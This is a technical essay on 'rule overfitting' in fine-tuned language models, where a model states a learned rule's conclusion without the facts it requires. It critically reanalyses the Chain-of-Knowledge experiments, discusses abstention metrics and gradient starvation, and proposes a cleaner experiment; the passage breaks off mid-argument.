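# Shortcut Learning in Fine-Tuned Language Models: Applying Learned Rules Without the Supporting Evidence

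## Fine-tuning, learned rules and supporting facts

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing (pretraining), then usually adapt it with a much smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want (fine-tuning). Either step can produce shortcut learning. A shortcut is a pattern that gives right answers on the training data but is not what makes those answers right. *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (2022) lists superficial correlation, being right for the wrong reasons, and the Clever Hans effect as other names for the phenomenon. The last is named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's posture.

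A model fine-tuned on worked examples of inference may learn to state a rule's conclusion whenever a question resembles its training data, even if the facts the rule requires are missing. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) named this shortcut "rule overfitting" in *Chain-of-Knowledge*. It is easy to miss because the output reads like a sound argument and the conclusion may happen to be true.

### What fine-tuning changes

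In the simplest kind of fine-tuning, each example pairs a question with a good answer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the mechanics in a chapter titled *Instruction Fine-Tuning*. Before this step, a model given "What is the capital of France?" might simply continue with more questions about capitals; afterwards it answers. The training objective is the same as in pretraining, except that developers usually mask the question, so that only the answer counts. For a question x and an answer made of the tokens (words or parts of words) y₁ to y_T, training pushes down this quantity:

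loss = −( log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T−1) )

Here p is the probability that the model assigns to each token of the reference answer, given everything before it. An optimiser adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, to raise these probabilities, and repeats this over thousands of pairs. If the reference answer includes reasoning steps, their tokens count the same as any others. No term in the formula measures whether a step has any support. A fact in the question affects the loss only to the extent that using it makes the answer easier to predict.

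A model has learned a pattern if its answers on new inputs follow that pattern, but many patterns usually fit the same training data. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a toy network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could have used shape, position, or even the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It did well on new pictures with the same layout but dropped to random guessing when the experimenters moved the shapes around, so it had learned position. Nothing in the training pictures indicated that it should use shape, and no test with the same layout could have exposed the mistake. The equivalent test for a model that reasons with rules is to remove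 a supporting fact.

### A rule and the facts it needs

A rule is an if-then pattern whose conclusion follows only when all its conditions hold. Zhang and colleagues give a homely one: a person lives in a city if they work for a company and the company is in that city. In symbols:

LiveIn(X, Y) ← WorkFor(X, Z) ∧ LocateIn(Z, Y)

The arrow means "if" and ∧ means "and". X stands for a person, Y for a city and Z for a company. The conclusion on the left is the head of the rule, and the conditions on the right are its body. A supporting fact is one that satisfies a condition in the body, as "Dana works for Veltro" satisfies WorkFor. Z appears twice, so both facts must be about the same company. The facts that Dana works for Veltro and that a different company is in Leeds do not together satisfy the body.

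Supporting facts can appear in the prompt, be stored in the model's parameters from earlier training, or follow from other facts by a rule. *ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020), a system and dataset for logic puzzles in plain English, counts a fact as true if the text states it or if it is the conclusion of another rule whose conditions are true. For example, if the text states that Veltro is on a certain street and that the street is in Leeds, a rule connecting the two facts establishes that the company is in Leeds.

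The employer rule has exceptions, because people commute. Zhang and colleagues drew their rules from a large database of facts and kept those whose head held in more than 60% of the cases where the body held. They therefore hedged their questions, asking which country someone "may" be a citizen of. Logic puzzles instead stipulate that a rule has no exceptions. This difference affects how firmly one may conclude the head when the body holds, but neither kind of rule gives any reason to conclude it when part of the body is missing.

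Suppose, then, that the employer rule holds without exception, and take the question "Which city does Dana live in?"

| Version | Facts available | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| All facts present | Dana works for Veltro. Veltro is in Leeds. | Leeds |
| Employer missing | Veltro is in Leeds. | The information does not settle the question |
| Company location missing | Dana works for Veltro. | The information does not settle the question |
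| Different valid rule available | Dana works for Veltro. Omar is Dana's husband. Omar lives in York. Married couples live in the same city. | York |

A model abstains when it answers that the information does not settle the question. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the subject, uses "abstention" more broadly for any refusal to answer, including refusals of harmful requests, but only abstention over insufficient information matters for rules and facts. Even within that narrower meaning, some replies are hard to classify. The grading instructions in *AbstentionBench* (2025), a collection of unanswerable questions, accept "I don't know" or a reply that points out what is wrong with the question, but not a direct answer without caveats. "The text doesn't say, but probably Leeds" falls between these, and Wen and colleagues would call it partial abstention, so whoever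 runs a test has to decide beforehand how to mark such replies.

The York version is included because a missing fact rules out one way of reaching an answer but may leave others. A model that abstains on this version is wrong. Zhang and colleagues wrote training answers that follow the same pattern. One starts with a rule about where a person went to school, then switches to a rule about the birthplace of the person's spouse because the school is unknown.

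An unsupported case is a question that resembles a rule's usual use but lacks at least one supporting fact. The model should abstain only if nothing else in the prompt or in its own knowledge settles the answer. Test makers fairly often mislabel such questions, and a model that reasons well then loses marks. *Instantiation-based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks using Language Models and Logical Solvers* (2025) reports six ProofWriter questions labeled "unknown" whose statements can be proved true or false, even though a formal logic generator produced the puzzles. Such errors are more common when people write the questions. For *Know What You Don't Know*, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) paid crowdworkers to write unanswerable questions about encyclopedia paragraphs, then checked 100 of them and found that 7% had an answer.

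### Four failures behind one wrong answer

Say the employer is missing, and the model answers "Leeds" anyway. At least four different things could have gone wrong.

The model may have followed an irrelevant cue, since the question asks for a city and Leeds is the only one in the text. Rajpurkar and colleagues pointed out that when every question in a reading test can be answered from the passage, a system only needs to pick the words that seem most related to the question, without checking that the passage supports them. They made sure the paragraph for each of their unanswerable questions contained a plausible wrong answer, and roughly half of all wrong answers on those questions, from both computers and people, matched it exactly. According to *Learning Shortcuts* (2024), fact-checking models that saw only the claim performed about as well as models that also saw the evidence. None of this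 requires a model to apply a rule. Adding a second city unrelated to Veltro, such as one Dana once visited, would help expose the cue, because a model that picks any nearby city would sometimes pick that one.

The model may instead have applied a valid rule without the facts it requires. The employer rule is valid, but there is no evidence that Dana works for Veltro. When fine-tuning causes this error, it is rule overfitting. The direct check is to compare the model's answers with and without the missing fact.

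Repeating a memorised answer is a separate problem, which arises easily with famous names but is very unlikely with an invented person like Dana. Song, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning*, give the example "Bill Gates went to Microsoft Building 99", from which a model may still extract that Gates is the founder of Microsoft, though the sentence only describes a visit. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023) tested for this effect by replacing the premise of each inference problem with a random one, so that "it follows" became a wrong answer. The models still gave that answer more often when they had separately classed the conclusion as true. Replacing real names with made-up ones removes most of the effect.

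Lastly, the model may have recalled a false fact. Its parameters might store "Dana works for Veltro", which is untrue, and the model then reasons correctly from it. Zhang and colleagues found an answer of this type, in which a model inferred a man's country from the team it said he coached, though he was not a coach. More accurate stored facts would fix that error, while better habits of checking might not.

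The format of the task makes these failures harder to separate. If the question is "Does Dana live in Leeds?" and the employer is missing, the model can answer "yes" and ignore the gap. If the question is "Which city does Dana live in?" and the company's location is missing, the prompt contains no city to name. The model has to supply one to apply the rule, as in "Veltro is in Leeds, so Dana lives in Leeds". A grader would reasonably count this as a false fact, although the model may hold no such fact. Asking separately where Veltro is can help distinguish the two cases. A consistent answer of "Leeds" points to a false memory, while "I don't know" suggests that the model made up the fact to complete the rule. A naming question with the employer missing falls between the two formats, because Leeds is in the prompt and the model only has to invent Dana's link to it. Error rates from yes-or-no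 and naming tests are therefore not directly comparable, even for the same model and rule.

### Whether silence means "false" or "unknown"

So far, a missing fact has left the answer unknown. This follows the open-world convention, under which a statement may be true, false or unknown. Some tests instead use a closed-world convention, under which anything that cannot be proved from the text is false. People use both in ordinary life, assuming that a train missing from the timetable does not run but that a town missing from a news story still exists.

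The choice of convention changes the correct answers about Dana. If the text leaves out the company's location, the closed-world answer to whether she lives in Leeds is "no", because the text doesn't prove that she does, while the open-world answer is "unknown". If the question is whether it is true that Dana does not live in Leeds, the closed-world answer is "yes", for the same reason. A model trained on one convention and tested on the other would appear to disregard evidence when it was only applying the convention it had learned. Tafjord and colleagues therefore released their puzzles in both forms, and test designers have to state which convention they use.

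Some tests leave out questions that can't be answered from the given facts. *Selection-Inference* (2022) used the open-world puzzles but removed every question whose answer was "unknown", because its method needed a chain of reasoning that ends in a definite true or false. That is sensible for training a system to write proofs, but scores on the remaining questions can't measure what a model does when the facts are insufficient.

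Tests built from natural text often don't state whether missing information means "no". For *Do Answers to Boolean Questions Need Explanations?* (2021), annotators rechecked yes-or-no questions from two existing datasets, all of which already had a "yes" or "no" answer. They marked 9% of the questions in one dataset and 13% in the other as unanswerable. One of these was whether American Nintendo 64 games work in Australia, which the passage never mentions. The omission may mean "no", or the writer may just not have thought of Australia.

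### Two measures, and why each needs the other

Supported accuracy is the share of questions that a model answers correctly when all the supporting facts are available. The unsupported-conclusion rate is the share of unsupported cases in which the model still gives the rule's conclusion. A good model scores high on the first and low on the second. Three imaginary models, tested under the open-world convention on the employer rule alone, show what each number misses:

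| Model | Supported accuracy | Unsupported-conclusion rate |
|---|---|---|
| Always gives the rule's conclusion | 100% | 100% |
| Always abstains | 0% | 0% |
| Checks the facts, then answers or abstains | 100% | 0% |

A model that always abstains is useless despite its perfect unsupported-conclusion rate. If a model never checks for the supporting facts but has perfect supported accuracy, anyone who tested it only on complete problems would think it could reason.

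A single score also hides how often a model guesses instead of abstaining. On the reading test by Rajpurkar and colleagues, a program that abstained on every question would have scored 48.9 out of 100, because nearly half of the test questions were unanswerable. The best real system at the time scored 66.3. Plain accuracy has the opposite problem, since it treats an abstention the same as a wrong answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of its models on short factual questions. They had similar accuracy, 24% and 22%, but the first answered 75% of the questions wrongly and the second only 26%, because the second abstained on about half. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that scoring by accuracy rewards unwarranted guessing.

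Published figures seldom measure exactly the unsupported-conclusion rate. Wen and colleagues list a measure of failure to abstain that also counts wrong answers to answerable questions, so it can rise when a model is bad at the task. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) report a closer measure in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*. In ten open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, they compared the model's strongest tendency to answer with its strongest tendency to abstain just before each reply began. On unanswerable questions, including some whose supporting document had been removed, the models leaned towards answering 27% of the time on average, with a range from 11% to 41%. That figure includes any answer, whether or not it is the conclusion of a particular rule. The models had also already been through instruction tuning, and without a rate from before tuning, the figure cannot show whether fine-tuning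 caused unsupported conclusions.

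## Rule overfitting in the Chain-of-Knowledge experiments

Zhang and colleagues came across rule overfitting while trying to teach small models to infer new facts from facts already stored in their parameters. They built a dataset of such inferences, KnowReason, and fine-tuned two open models on it. Both models improved at the task, but they usually did worse when a question required a rule that wasn't in the training data. The researchers concluded that the models were blindly applying rules they had learned in training. They then rewrote the training answers to show a reasoner who notices a missing fact and tries another rule, and scores on unfamiliar rules rose.

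That rise is reasonably well supported. The evidence for its explanation is much weaker, because the experiments never removed a supporting fact and counted how often the model still drew the conclusion.

### From a database to training answers

The rules came from Wikidata5m, a database covering about five million people, places and things. It stores each fact as a triple made of two entities and the relation between them, such as (Dana, works for, Veltro). A program searched this data for triangles. It started from one triple, found a second that begins where the first ends, such as (Veltro, located in, Leeds), and then checked whether a third linked the first entity to the last, such as (Dana, lives in, Leeds). Each triangle is an instance of a possible rule, in this case the employer rule.

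Plenty of triangles are coincidences, so Zhang and colleagues kept a rule only if it had at least 1,000 instances and a confidence above 0.6:

confidence = y / x

Here x is the number of cases in which the body holds, and y is the number of those in which the head also holds. If the database lists 2,000 people whose employer has a known location, and 1,300 of them live in the same city, the employer rule has a confidence of 0.65 and passes. The other 700 may live elsewhere, or the database may not record where they live. Under the closed-world convention, the formula counts both as exceptions, so a rule may be more reliable than its confidence suggests.

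The researchers made longer rules by joining short ones. One short rule in their data infers a town's country from the citizenship of someone born there. A longer version replaces the citizenship with two other facts, where that person lives and which country that place is in. A rule with two facts in its body is a "2-hop" rule, one with three is a "3-hop" rule, and so on.

Joining rules also compounds their exceptions. If two rules each hold 60% of the time and their exceptions are unrelated, a chain of both gives a sound result only about 36% of the time, though it may also give some correct answers by luck. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some of their rules may be unreasonable. Under one published 4-hop rule, the child of a person's spouse is that person's distant relative. Three of the rule's five conditions (where the person was born, who their parent is and the parent's citizenship)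 have no bearing on the conclusion, so a model could skip them and still reason soundly.

The researchers turned each rule instance into a training example by having a language model write a sentence template for each relation, filling in the names, and having a model polish the result. The rule's head became the question, and its body became the reasoning in the answer. One question is which country Anykid might be a citizen of. In the training answer, Anykid belongs to a team called Cckqlvy, which is from the country Vevedgta, so Anykid may be a citizen of Vevedgta. The researchers sampled all rules equally to guard against path dependency.

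### Invented names and stored facts

The strange names are meant to rule out memorised answers. A correct answer about Anykid has to come from the rule, a lucky guess or some pattern in the new data.

But a model also has no information about Anykid's team, so Zhang and colleagues first had to train their models on the supporting facts. They gathered the facts about each entity in groups of up to ten and asked a language model to write four versions of a paragraph describing each group. They then continued pretraining their models on these paragraphs before fine-tuning. The prompt told the writing model to keep the meaning unchanged, but it still added claims. For example, a paragraph about a company headquartered in the invented city of Dyxeti praises the city's business environment. To keep the answers from leaking, the researchers discarded any rule instance whose conclusion was also a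 supporting fact in another instance. They also included the reasoning examples in this extra pretraining to help the models retrieve the stored facts, so the training rules appeared both there and in fine-tuning.

The test questions came without any facts in the prompt. The model had to recall the facts, choose a rule and combine the two, and a wrong answer could come from a failure at any of these steps. The experiments did not test the individual facts separately, which would have shown how much the models remembered. *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (2026) describes a design that includes such a test. It takes a path through a database, such as one from an organ to a gene active there to a chemical related to that gene, and splits it into single facts. A model is fine-tuned on those facts, then answers memorisation questions about each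 one and a question that requires combining them. If it answers the memorisation questions correctly but fails the combined one, forgetting is not the cause.

Storing facts this way risks false recall as well as forgetting. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) analyses models that must learn general rules and arbitrary facts together, and shows that the two compete for a model's limited capacity. It also shows that if a model can store only a limited amount of information about each random fact, it can't recall a sizeable share of the true ones without also accepting some false ones, even if it saw every fact in training. Anykid's team is such an arbitrary fact. A model that outputs "Dana works for Veltro" when no paragraph contains that fact may therefore be unable to tell a stored fact from an absent one. If so, training it to check more often would help less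 than if it had simply failed to check.

Invented names don't remove every shortcut either. The published training examples include four questions about countries, and the answer to three of them is Vevedgta. Four examples are too few to show how often that answer occurs in the whole dataset, but Wikidata has far more people from some countries than from others, and renaming the countries doesn't change that. A model could get some questions right by answering "Vevedgta" whenever it is asked about a country. Testing a program that always gives the most common answer would show how many questions can be answered this way.

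### Training by trial and error

Zhang and colleagues thought that their first set of training answers caused the overfitting, since every answer picked a rule and found all its facts straight away. Their remedy was a procedure for writing answers that contain false starts:

1. Pick a rule whose head matches the question.
2. Go through the conditions in its body and look for a fact that satisfies each one.
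3. If a fact is missing, record the failed attempt and what it lacked, then return to step 1 with a different rule.
4. If every condition has its fact, state the head as the answer.

In the version of the Dana example where her employer is unknown but her husband Omar lives in York, the procedure picks the employer rule and looks for a fact of the form "Dana works for Z". It finds none, so it records the failure and picks the rule that married couples live in the same city. It finds that Dana's husband is Omar and that he lives in York, and concludes that Dana lives there too. The training answer would read something like "One way to find out is through Dana's employer, but it is unclear where she works, so this path doesn't apply. Dana is married to Omar, who lives in York, so she may live in York." Fine-tuning on such text rewards the model for expressing uncertainty as well as giving the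 answer.

A program that writes these answers can look a fact up in a list. The model has to rely on its memory, and it may learn to repeat the wording of the check without checking. It might open with a failed attempt because training answers often do, whether or not the fact is missing. At least one published example would encourage this. The question is which country Qzdhsdq belongs to. The answer starts with a rule about official languages and drops it because someone's military branch is unknown, but that condition belongs to the next rule it tries, not to the language rule.

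The procedure also never ends in abstention. The prompt that accompanied these examples told the model to switch paths when it lacked a supporting fact, "until you can get the answer". If the employer were missing and there were no husband to try instead, this instruction would give the model no point at which to stop. The method teaches a model to look for a better-supported answer and assumes that one exists.

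### Scores on seen and unseen rules

Zhang and colleagues tested Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, two open models that are small and old by current standards. The seen-rule test used reasoning paths that occurred in the fine-tuning data, and the unseen-rule test used paths that did not. Each test had 603 questions, 201 for each rule length from 2-hop to 4-hop.

Without fine-tuning, the models could barely do the task. When simply told to think step by step, Mistral got 5.64% of the seen-rule questions and 5.14% of the unseen-rule questions right, and Llama got 6.97% on both. Six worked examples in the prompt brought the scores to between 6% and 9%. Fine-tuning did more:

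| Model | Rules in training | Plain: seen | Plain: unseen | Trial and error: seen | Trial and error: unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 2-hop | 13.27% | 10.28% | 10.28% | 12.94% |
| Mistral-7B | 2- and 3-hop | 17.58% | 13.43% | 20.07% | 21.56% |
| Mistral-7B | 2- to 4-hop | 17.08% | 17.41% | 18.57% | 21.39% |
| Llama-3-8B | 2-hop | 14.76% | 10.12% | 14.59% | 15.92% |
| Llama-3-8B | 2- and 3-hop | 16.75% | 16.42% | 16.58% | 21.39% |
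| Llama-3-8B | 2- to 4-hop | 19.07% | 16.09% | 19.24% | 19.24% |

The evidence for rule overfitting comes from the two "plain" columns. In four of the six rows, the model did between 3 and 5 points worse on unseen rules than on seen ones. Mistral trained on all three lengths did slightly better on unseen rules. Llama trained on 2-hop and 3-hop rules did a third of a point worse, a difference of two questions out of 603.

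That Llama row also has one of the larger gains from trial and error, from 16.42% to 21.39% on unseen rules. If the gap measures rule overfitting, there was almost none in this row for the method to reduce. Either the gap is a poor measure of rule overfitting, or the method helps in some way other than reducing it.

Trial and error raised the unseen-rule score in all six rows, by nearly 5 points on average, and barely changed the seen-rule score. This is the best evidence in the study that the new training answers taught the models something useful. But even the highest-scoring model got more than three-quarters of the questions wrong.

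### How much could be chance

With 603 questions, luck in which questions made it into the test moves a score noticeably. The usual estimate of this sampling error, for a share p of correct answers among n questions, is

standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

The standard error for Llama's 16.42% is 1.5 percentage points, so another set of similar questions could easily have given a score anywhere from about 13.5% to 19.4%. A difference between two scores is less certain than either score. Llama's rise of 5 points, from 99 correct answers to 129, has a 95% range of roughly 0.6 to 9.4 points. Mistral's biggest rise, 8.1 points, has a range of 3.9 to 12.4. Three of the six rises are too large to be explained by sampling error alone. This calculation treats the two scores as if they came from different questions, but they came from the same ones, so a question-by-question comparison would probably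 be more precise.

The gaps between seen and unseen rules are less reliable. Only two of the six exceed their margin of error: the gap for Llama trained on 2-hop rules and, narrowly, the gap for Mistral trained on 2-hop and 3-hop rules.

Even these margins are too narrow, because they treat each question as an independent trial. The 603 questions in the unseen-rule test came from only 105 rules, and those in the seen-rule test came from 290. A model that handles a rule badly will tend to miss all the questions built on it. Even a weak correlation of 0.1 between questions that share a rule would widen the margin of error on the unseen-rule score by about a fifth. A few hard rules among the 105 could also produce a gap between the two scores by themselves.

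The two tests may differ in more than familiarity. After trial-and-error training, five of the six models did better on unseen rules than on seen ones, and the sixth did equally well on both. For Llama trained on 2-hop and 3-hop rules, the difference is 4.8 points, slightly larger than any of the gaps attributed to overfitting. Having seen a rule should not make it harder to use. The unseen-rule questions may have been easier, in which case the plain models' gaps understate the overfitting. Or differences of this size may arise for reasons unrelated to overfitting.

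The labels "seen" and "unseen" are also imprecise for some of the models. A model trained only on 2-hop rules was not trained on the longer rules in either test, although its training may have included the short rules that make them up. On the 2-hop questions, where the labels apply, Mistral trained on 2-hop rules got 24 of 201 right with seen rules and 34 of 201 with unseen ones, the reverse of what overfitting predicts. Its overall gap comes entirely from the longer questions. Llama's gap in the same setting is 28 questions, 20 of which come from the longer questions. Only training on all three lengths covered every rule in the seen-rule test. Mistral's gap in that setting is slightly negative, and Llama's is 3 points with a margin of error of more than 4.

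The choice of when to stop training is another problem. Fine-tuning passes over the data several times, and each pass (an epoch) produces a slightly different model. Zhang and colleagues picked the epoch that scored best on the evaluation sets themselves, so the reported scores are partly luck. If three epochs were equally good and their scores varied independently with a standard error of 1.5 points, the best score would be about 1.3 points too high on average. Scores from neighbouring epochs move together, so the real effect is probably smaller, and it should raise the scores of both training methods similarly. But it also means that the model was chosen using the same unseen rules that were supposed to test it. Choosing the epoch with a separate set of questions would have avoided this.

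### Wrong rules and wrong facts

Zhang and colleagues also sorted the wrong answers by whether the first error was in the choice of rule, the first fact or the second fact.

| Test | Wrong rule | Wrong first fact | Wrong second fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen rules | 34.78% | 38.89% | 26.32% |
| Unseen rules | 63.15% | 23.27% | 13.57% |

These figures are shares of the errors, but the plain models got between 80% and 90% of the questions wrong on both tests, so different error totals can't explain the shift from facts to rules. When the right rule was not in the training data, the models went wrong mostly by taking an unsuitable path.

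This could mean that the models used familiar rules, but it could equally mean that they didn't know the right one. A model that checks its facts carefully but has never learned that married couples usually live together will also struggle to choose a rule for Dana. To distinguish between these explanations, a grader would have to record whether the unsuitable rule came from the training data and whether its supporting facts were missing.

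The rule-error category may also leave out the failure that "rule overfitting" describes. The published example is an answer that infers the origin of Nzwscwm from a book whose author is a citizen of it. The researchers object that this reasoning path makes no sense, so the fault is in the rule itself. If a model instead made up an employer for Dana in order to use the valid employer rule, its mistake would probably count as a wrong first fact, as it did when the model inferred a man's country from a team he never coached. Errors of fact fell from 65% of all errors on seen rules to 37% on unseen ones. If unsupported uses of valid rules are among them, those uses may well be more common on familiar rules, as overfitting would predict, but the study doesn't count them separately from facts the model simply recalled wrongly.

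Zhang and colleagues found that some answers marked wrong had followed a suitable path through correct facts to a valid entity other than the one in the answer key. A person can be a citizen of two countries, or a film can have several actors, but the key lists only one. All the accuracy figures are therefore somewhat too low, and a test meant to catch unsupported conclusions should avoid relations that allow several right answers.

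### Real names and outside tests

The researchers repeated the comparison with Mistral on real people and places. They did not need to teach the model new facts, but it might already know the answers, so they probed its knowledge first and built the questions around the results. Without examples or fine-tuning, it scored 0.00% on both tests, as expected if the probing had removed every question it could already answer.

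After plain fine-tuning, the model scored 27.00% on seen rules and 21.89% on unseen rules, the largest gap in the study. Trial and error closed the gap, with scores of 21.33% on seen rules and 22.22% on unseen rules. But almost all of the change came from seen rules, where the model lost 5.67 points, while it gained only 0.33 on unseen rules. Zhang and colleagues describe this as reduced dependency on rules with improved performance on unseen ones. The reduced dependency is a fair reading of the scores, but a gain of 0.33 points is hardly an improvement. Someone who wanted correct answers would choose the plain model if most questions used seen rules, and otherwise would have little reason to prefer either model.

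They also ran the trial-and-error version of Mistral on four existing tests to see whether the training carried over to other kinds of reasoning. Its score rose from 66.5 to 68.1 on CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge), from 53.2 to 54.7 on BIG-Bench Hard (23 varied tasks chosen for difficulty), and from 81.2 to 82.3 on the easier half of ARC, a collection of school science questions. On the harder half, ARC-Challenge, it fell from 72.2 to 69.4, a bigger change than any of the rises. If the researchers used the standard ARC-Challenge test of 1,172 questions, the standard error of the difference is about 1.9 points, so the drop could be due to chance, as could a rise of one or two points on a test of similar size. They compared the trained model only with the original Mistral, not with the plainly fine-tuned one, so we can't tell from these results whether trial and error caused any of the changes.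 None of the four tests measures what a model does when a supporting fact is missing.

### An experiment that would isolate rule overfitting

The two kinds of training differed in several ways. Trial-and-error answers were longer, so each example gave the model more text to learn from. They often contained more than one rule, which may have taught the model a wider range of rules. The trial-and-error prompt also included an instruction to backtrack, which the plain models' prompt did not. Any of these differences could raise scores on unseen rules even if the model never learned to check facts.

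Later research has not settled the matter. DBLP, a computer science bibliography, lists the work by Zhang and colleagues only as a 2024 preprint, and few others seem to have adopted the term "rule overfitting". Research on the underlying skill has continued under other names. In *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning* (2026), models were fine-tuned with reinforcement learning on rule-generated problems, and their written reasoning contained more and more correct intermediate answers. Intermediate answers are more direct evidence than a final score that a model is finding the facts it needs, but they don't measure what it does when a fact is missing.

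A direct test would use matched pairs of invented people. The training paragraphs would give Dana's employer and the employer's city, and give similar details for her counterpart, Mira, but omit Mira's employer. Leaving a fact out of the training text is simpler than deleting it from a trained model. The rules should have no exceptions or unnecessary conditions like those in the distant-relative rule, and each question should have only one right answer. Before asking any question that needs a rule, the experimenters would test the model on each fact. They would keep only the pairs for which it correctly names Dana's employer and answers that Mira's is unknown, which excludes cases where it fails to recall Dana's employer or invents one for Mira.

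The model must also be allowed to abstain, and the scoring must reward it for abstaining when it should. *Composition Collapse* (2026), which tests whether models can combine facts they know, has a workable scheme. It accepts "Insufficient evidence" as an answer but counts it as correct only when the model could not have known the answer from its training data, as with invented entities. Abstaining counts as wrong for real facts from before the end of a model's training. In the twin design, abstaining would be right for Mira and wrong for Dana.

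Four versions of the same model would then answer the same questions with the same prompt:

| Version | What it controls for |
|---|---|
| Facts learned, no reasoning examples | How often the model draws unsupported conclusions before fine-tuning |
| Plain reasoning examples | The effect of fine-tuning itself |
| Longer examples with two rules, both fully supported | Extra text and extra rules, without any missing fact |
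| Trial-and-error examples | The effect of seeing a missing fact noticed |

Half of the questions would use rules from the fine-tuning examples, and half would use rules that appeared only in the earlier paragraphs. For each version, the experimenters would report supported accuracy on the Danas and the unsupported-conclusion rate on the Miras. They would use separate questions to choose the epoch. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the unsupported-conclusion rate from 30% to 20%, they would need about 290 Miras for each version and each kind of rule, and more if many questions shared a rule.

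If fine-tuning on plain examples causes rule overfitting, the plain version should have a higher unsupported-conclusion rate than the version with no reasoning examples, and the increase should be larger for rules that appear in the examples than for other rules. An equal increase for both would suggest a general habit of answering. If the rate is already high without reasoning examples, the habit predates the fine-tuning. If trial-and-error examples teach a model to look for its facts, they should lower the rate more than the longer examples do, without making the model abstain on the Danas.

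## Why training can teach a conclusion without its conditions

Rule overfitting does not require faulty training data. A model could pick it up from answers that are all true and all properly supported. The argument has three premises:

1. The training examples show a rule only where its supporting facts hold.
2. Several functions fit those examples equally well, including some that ignore one of the facts.
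3. Training may settle on a function that ignores a fact.

Some datasets show only supported uses of a rule, as in the plain answers that Zhang and colleagues wrote, where all the facts were found straight away. Morishita, Morio and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Principled Synthetic Logic Corpus*, made the argument for logic problems in general. If a model trains on many problems that state F, G and "if F and G, then H", with H as the answer, it may also answer H when a problem leaves out G. It should conclude nothing in that case, but no training example has shown it that. Morishita and colleagues say they often saw this error in preliminary experiments, but they give no error rates, so the evidence is anecdotal.

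### Rules that fit the same examples

Let F be "Dana works for Veltro", G be "Veltro is in Leeds" and H be "Dana lives in Leeds". The list below shows four functions a model might learn, with a dash where the function does not give the conclusion.

| F stated? | G stated? | "F and G" | "F alone" | "G alone" | "Always H" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | H | H | H | H |
| Yes | No | – | H | – | H |
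| No | Yes | – | – | H | H |
| No | No | – | – | – | H |

Examples with both facts cover only the top row, where all four functions agree. The functions therefore have the same training loss and the same supported accuracy, and differ only in their unsupported-conclusion rates. In total, 2³ = 8 functions fit the top row, because each of the three lower rows can have either output. For a rule with three conditions, the number is 2⁷ = 128.

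If adding a fact never removes a conclusion, a function that withholds H whenever exactly one fact is missing must also withhold it when several are missing. For a rule with five conditions, ruling out the alternatives therefore takes only five kinds of unsupported case, each missing a different fact, rather than all 31 incomplete combinations. Cases that lack every fact are much less useful. In the table, they rule out "always H" but not "F alone" or "G alone".

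The form of the question also matters. If the training questions ask which city someone lives in, and the cities vary, a model has to read the city from G instead of always answering "Leeds". But it can still ignore F unless the prompt also mentions other companies in other cities, so that it needs F to choose between them. Even then, the examples wouldn't show what to do when F is missing. A model could use the employer when the text gives one and otherwise pick any city.

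Morishita and colleagues point out that the same gap exists for the content of the facts. If every training example is about the Earth, the examples also fit a rule that works only for statements about the Earth. They argue that people choose between such rules by preferring simple ones, and that it is unclear how a language model would choose, since it extracts only what its examples contain. But every learner has to favour some functions over others, because training must end with one function even when several fit the examples. The important question is which functions the training procedure favours.

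### How a cue crowds out the evidence

A logistic model with two inputs, a cue and the real evidence, is enough to show one such preference. It computes the probability p that the conclusion is right:

score = (cue weight × cue) + (evidence weight × evidence)

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

The label is 1 if the conclusion is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training moves each weight against its gradient, which is

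gradient = (p − label) × input

Both weights start at zero, so the score is 0 and p is 0.5. On an example with label 1, the error (p − label) has a size of 0.5. Suppose the cue is easier to learn, perhaps because its input is ten times as large, and its weight soon raises the score to 4. Then p is 0.982 and the size of the error is only 0.018. The evidence is still as informative as before, but updates to its weight are about 28 times smaller because the cue has already removed most of the error that drives them.

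*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect "gradient starvation" and showed that the most frequent features of a class slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives an example with a two-layer network of 500 hidden units that sorts points into two classes. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network used both coordinates of each point. After a slight shift made the classes separable by a straight line, the network used only the horizontal coordinate.

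The effect is strongest when the cue never fails. If the cue gives a score of 4 and the label is 0, the error is 0.982, about 55 times as large as on an ordinary example. If a cue is right 90% of the time, a model that relies on it alone does best with a score of about 2.2. The average training signal for learning the evidence is then 0.18, more than a third of its initial value. A modest number of counterexamples can therefore keep the model learning to use the evidence. Fine-tuning on supported cases alone provides no counterexamples, because every question that looks like a use of the rule has the rule's conclusion as its answer.

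### Whether pretraining fills the gap

One objection is that fine-tuning is only the last part of a model's training. Pretraining text contains many examples of people saying that they don't know something because they lack a fact. A model may therefore have learned, before fine-tuning begins, not to draw a conclusion when the evidence for it is missing.

That is a good reason to doubt that fine-tuning data alone determine what a model does, but starting with the right rule doesn't guarantee keeping it. Suppose pretraining has produced a logistic model with this score, where F and G are 1 if stated and 0 if not:

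score = −6 + 4F + 4G

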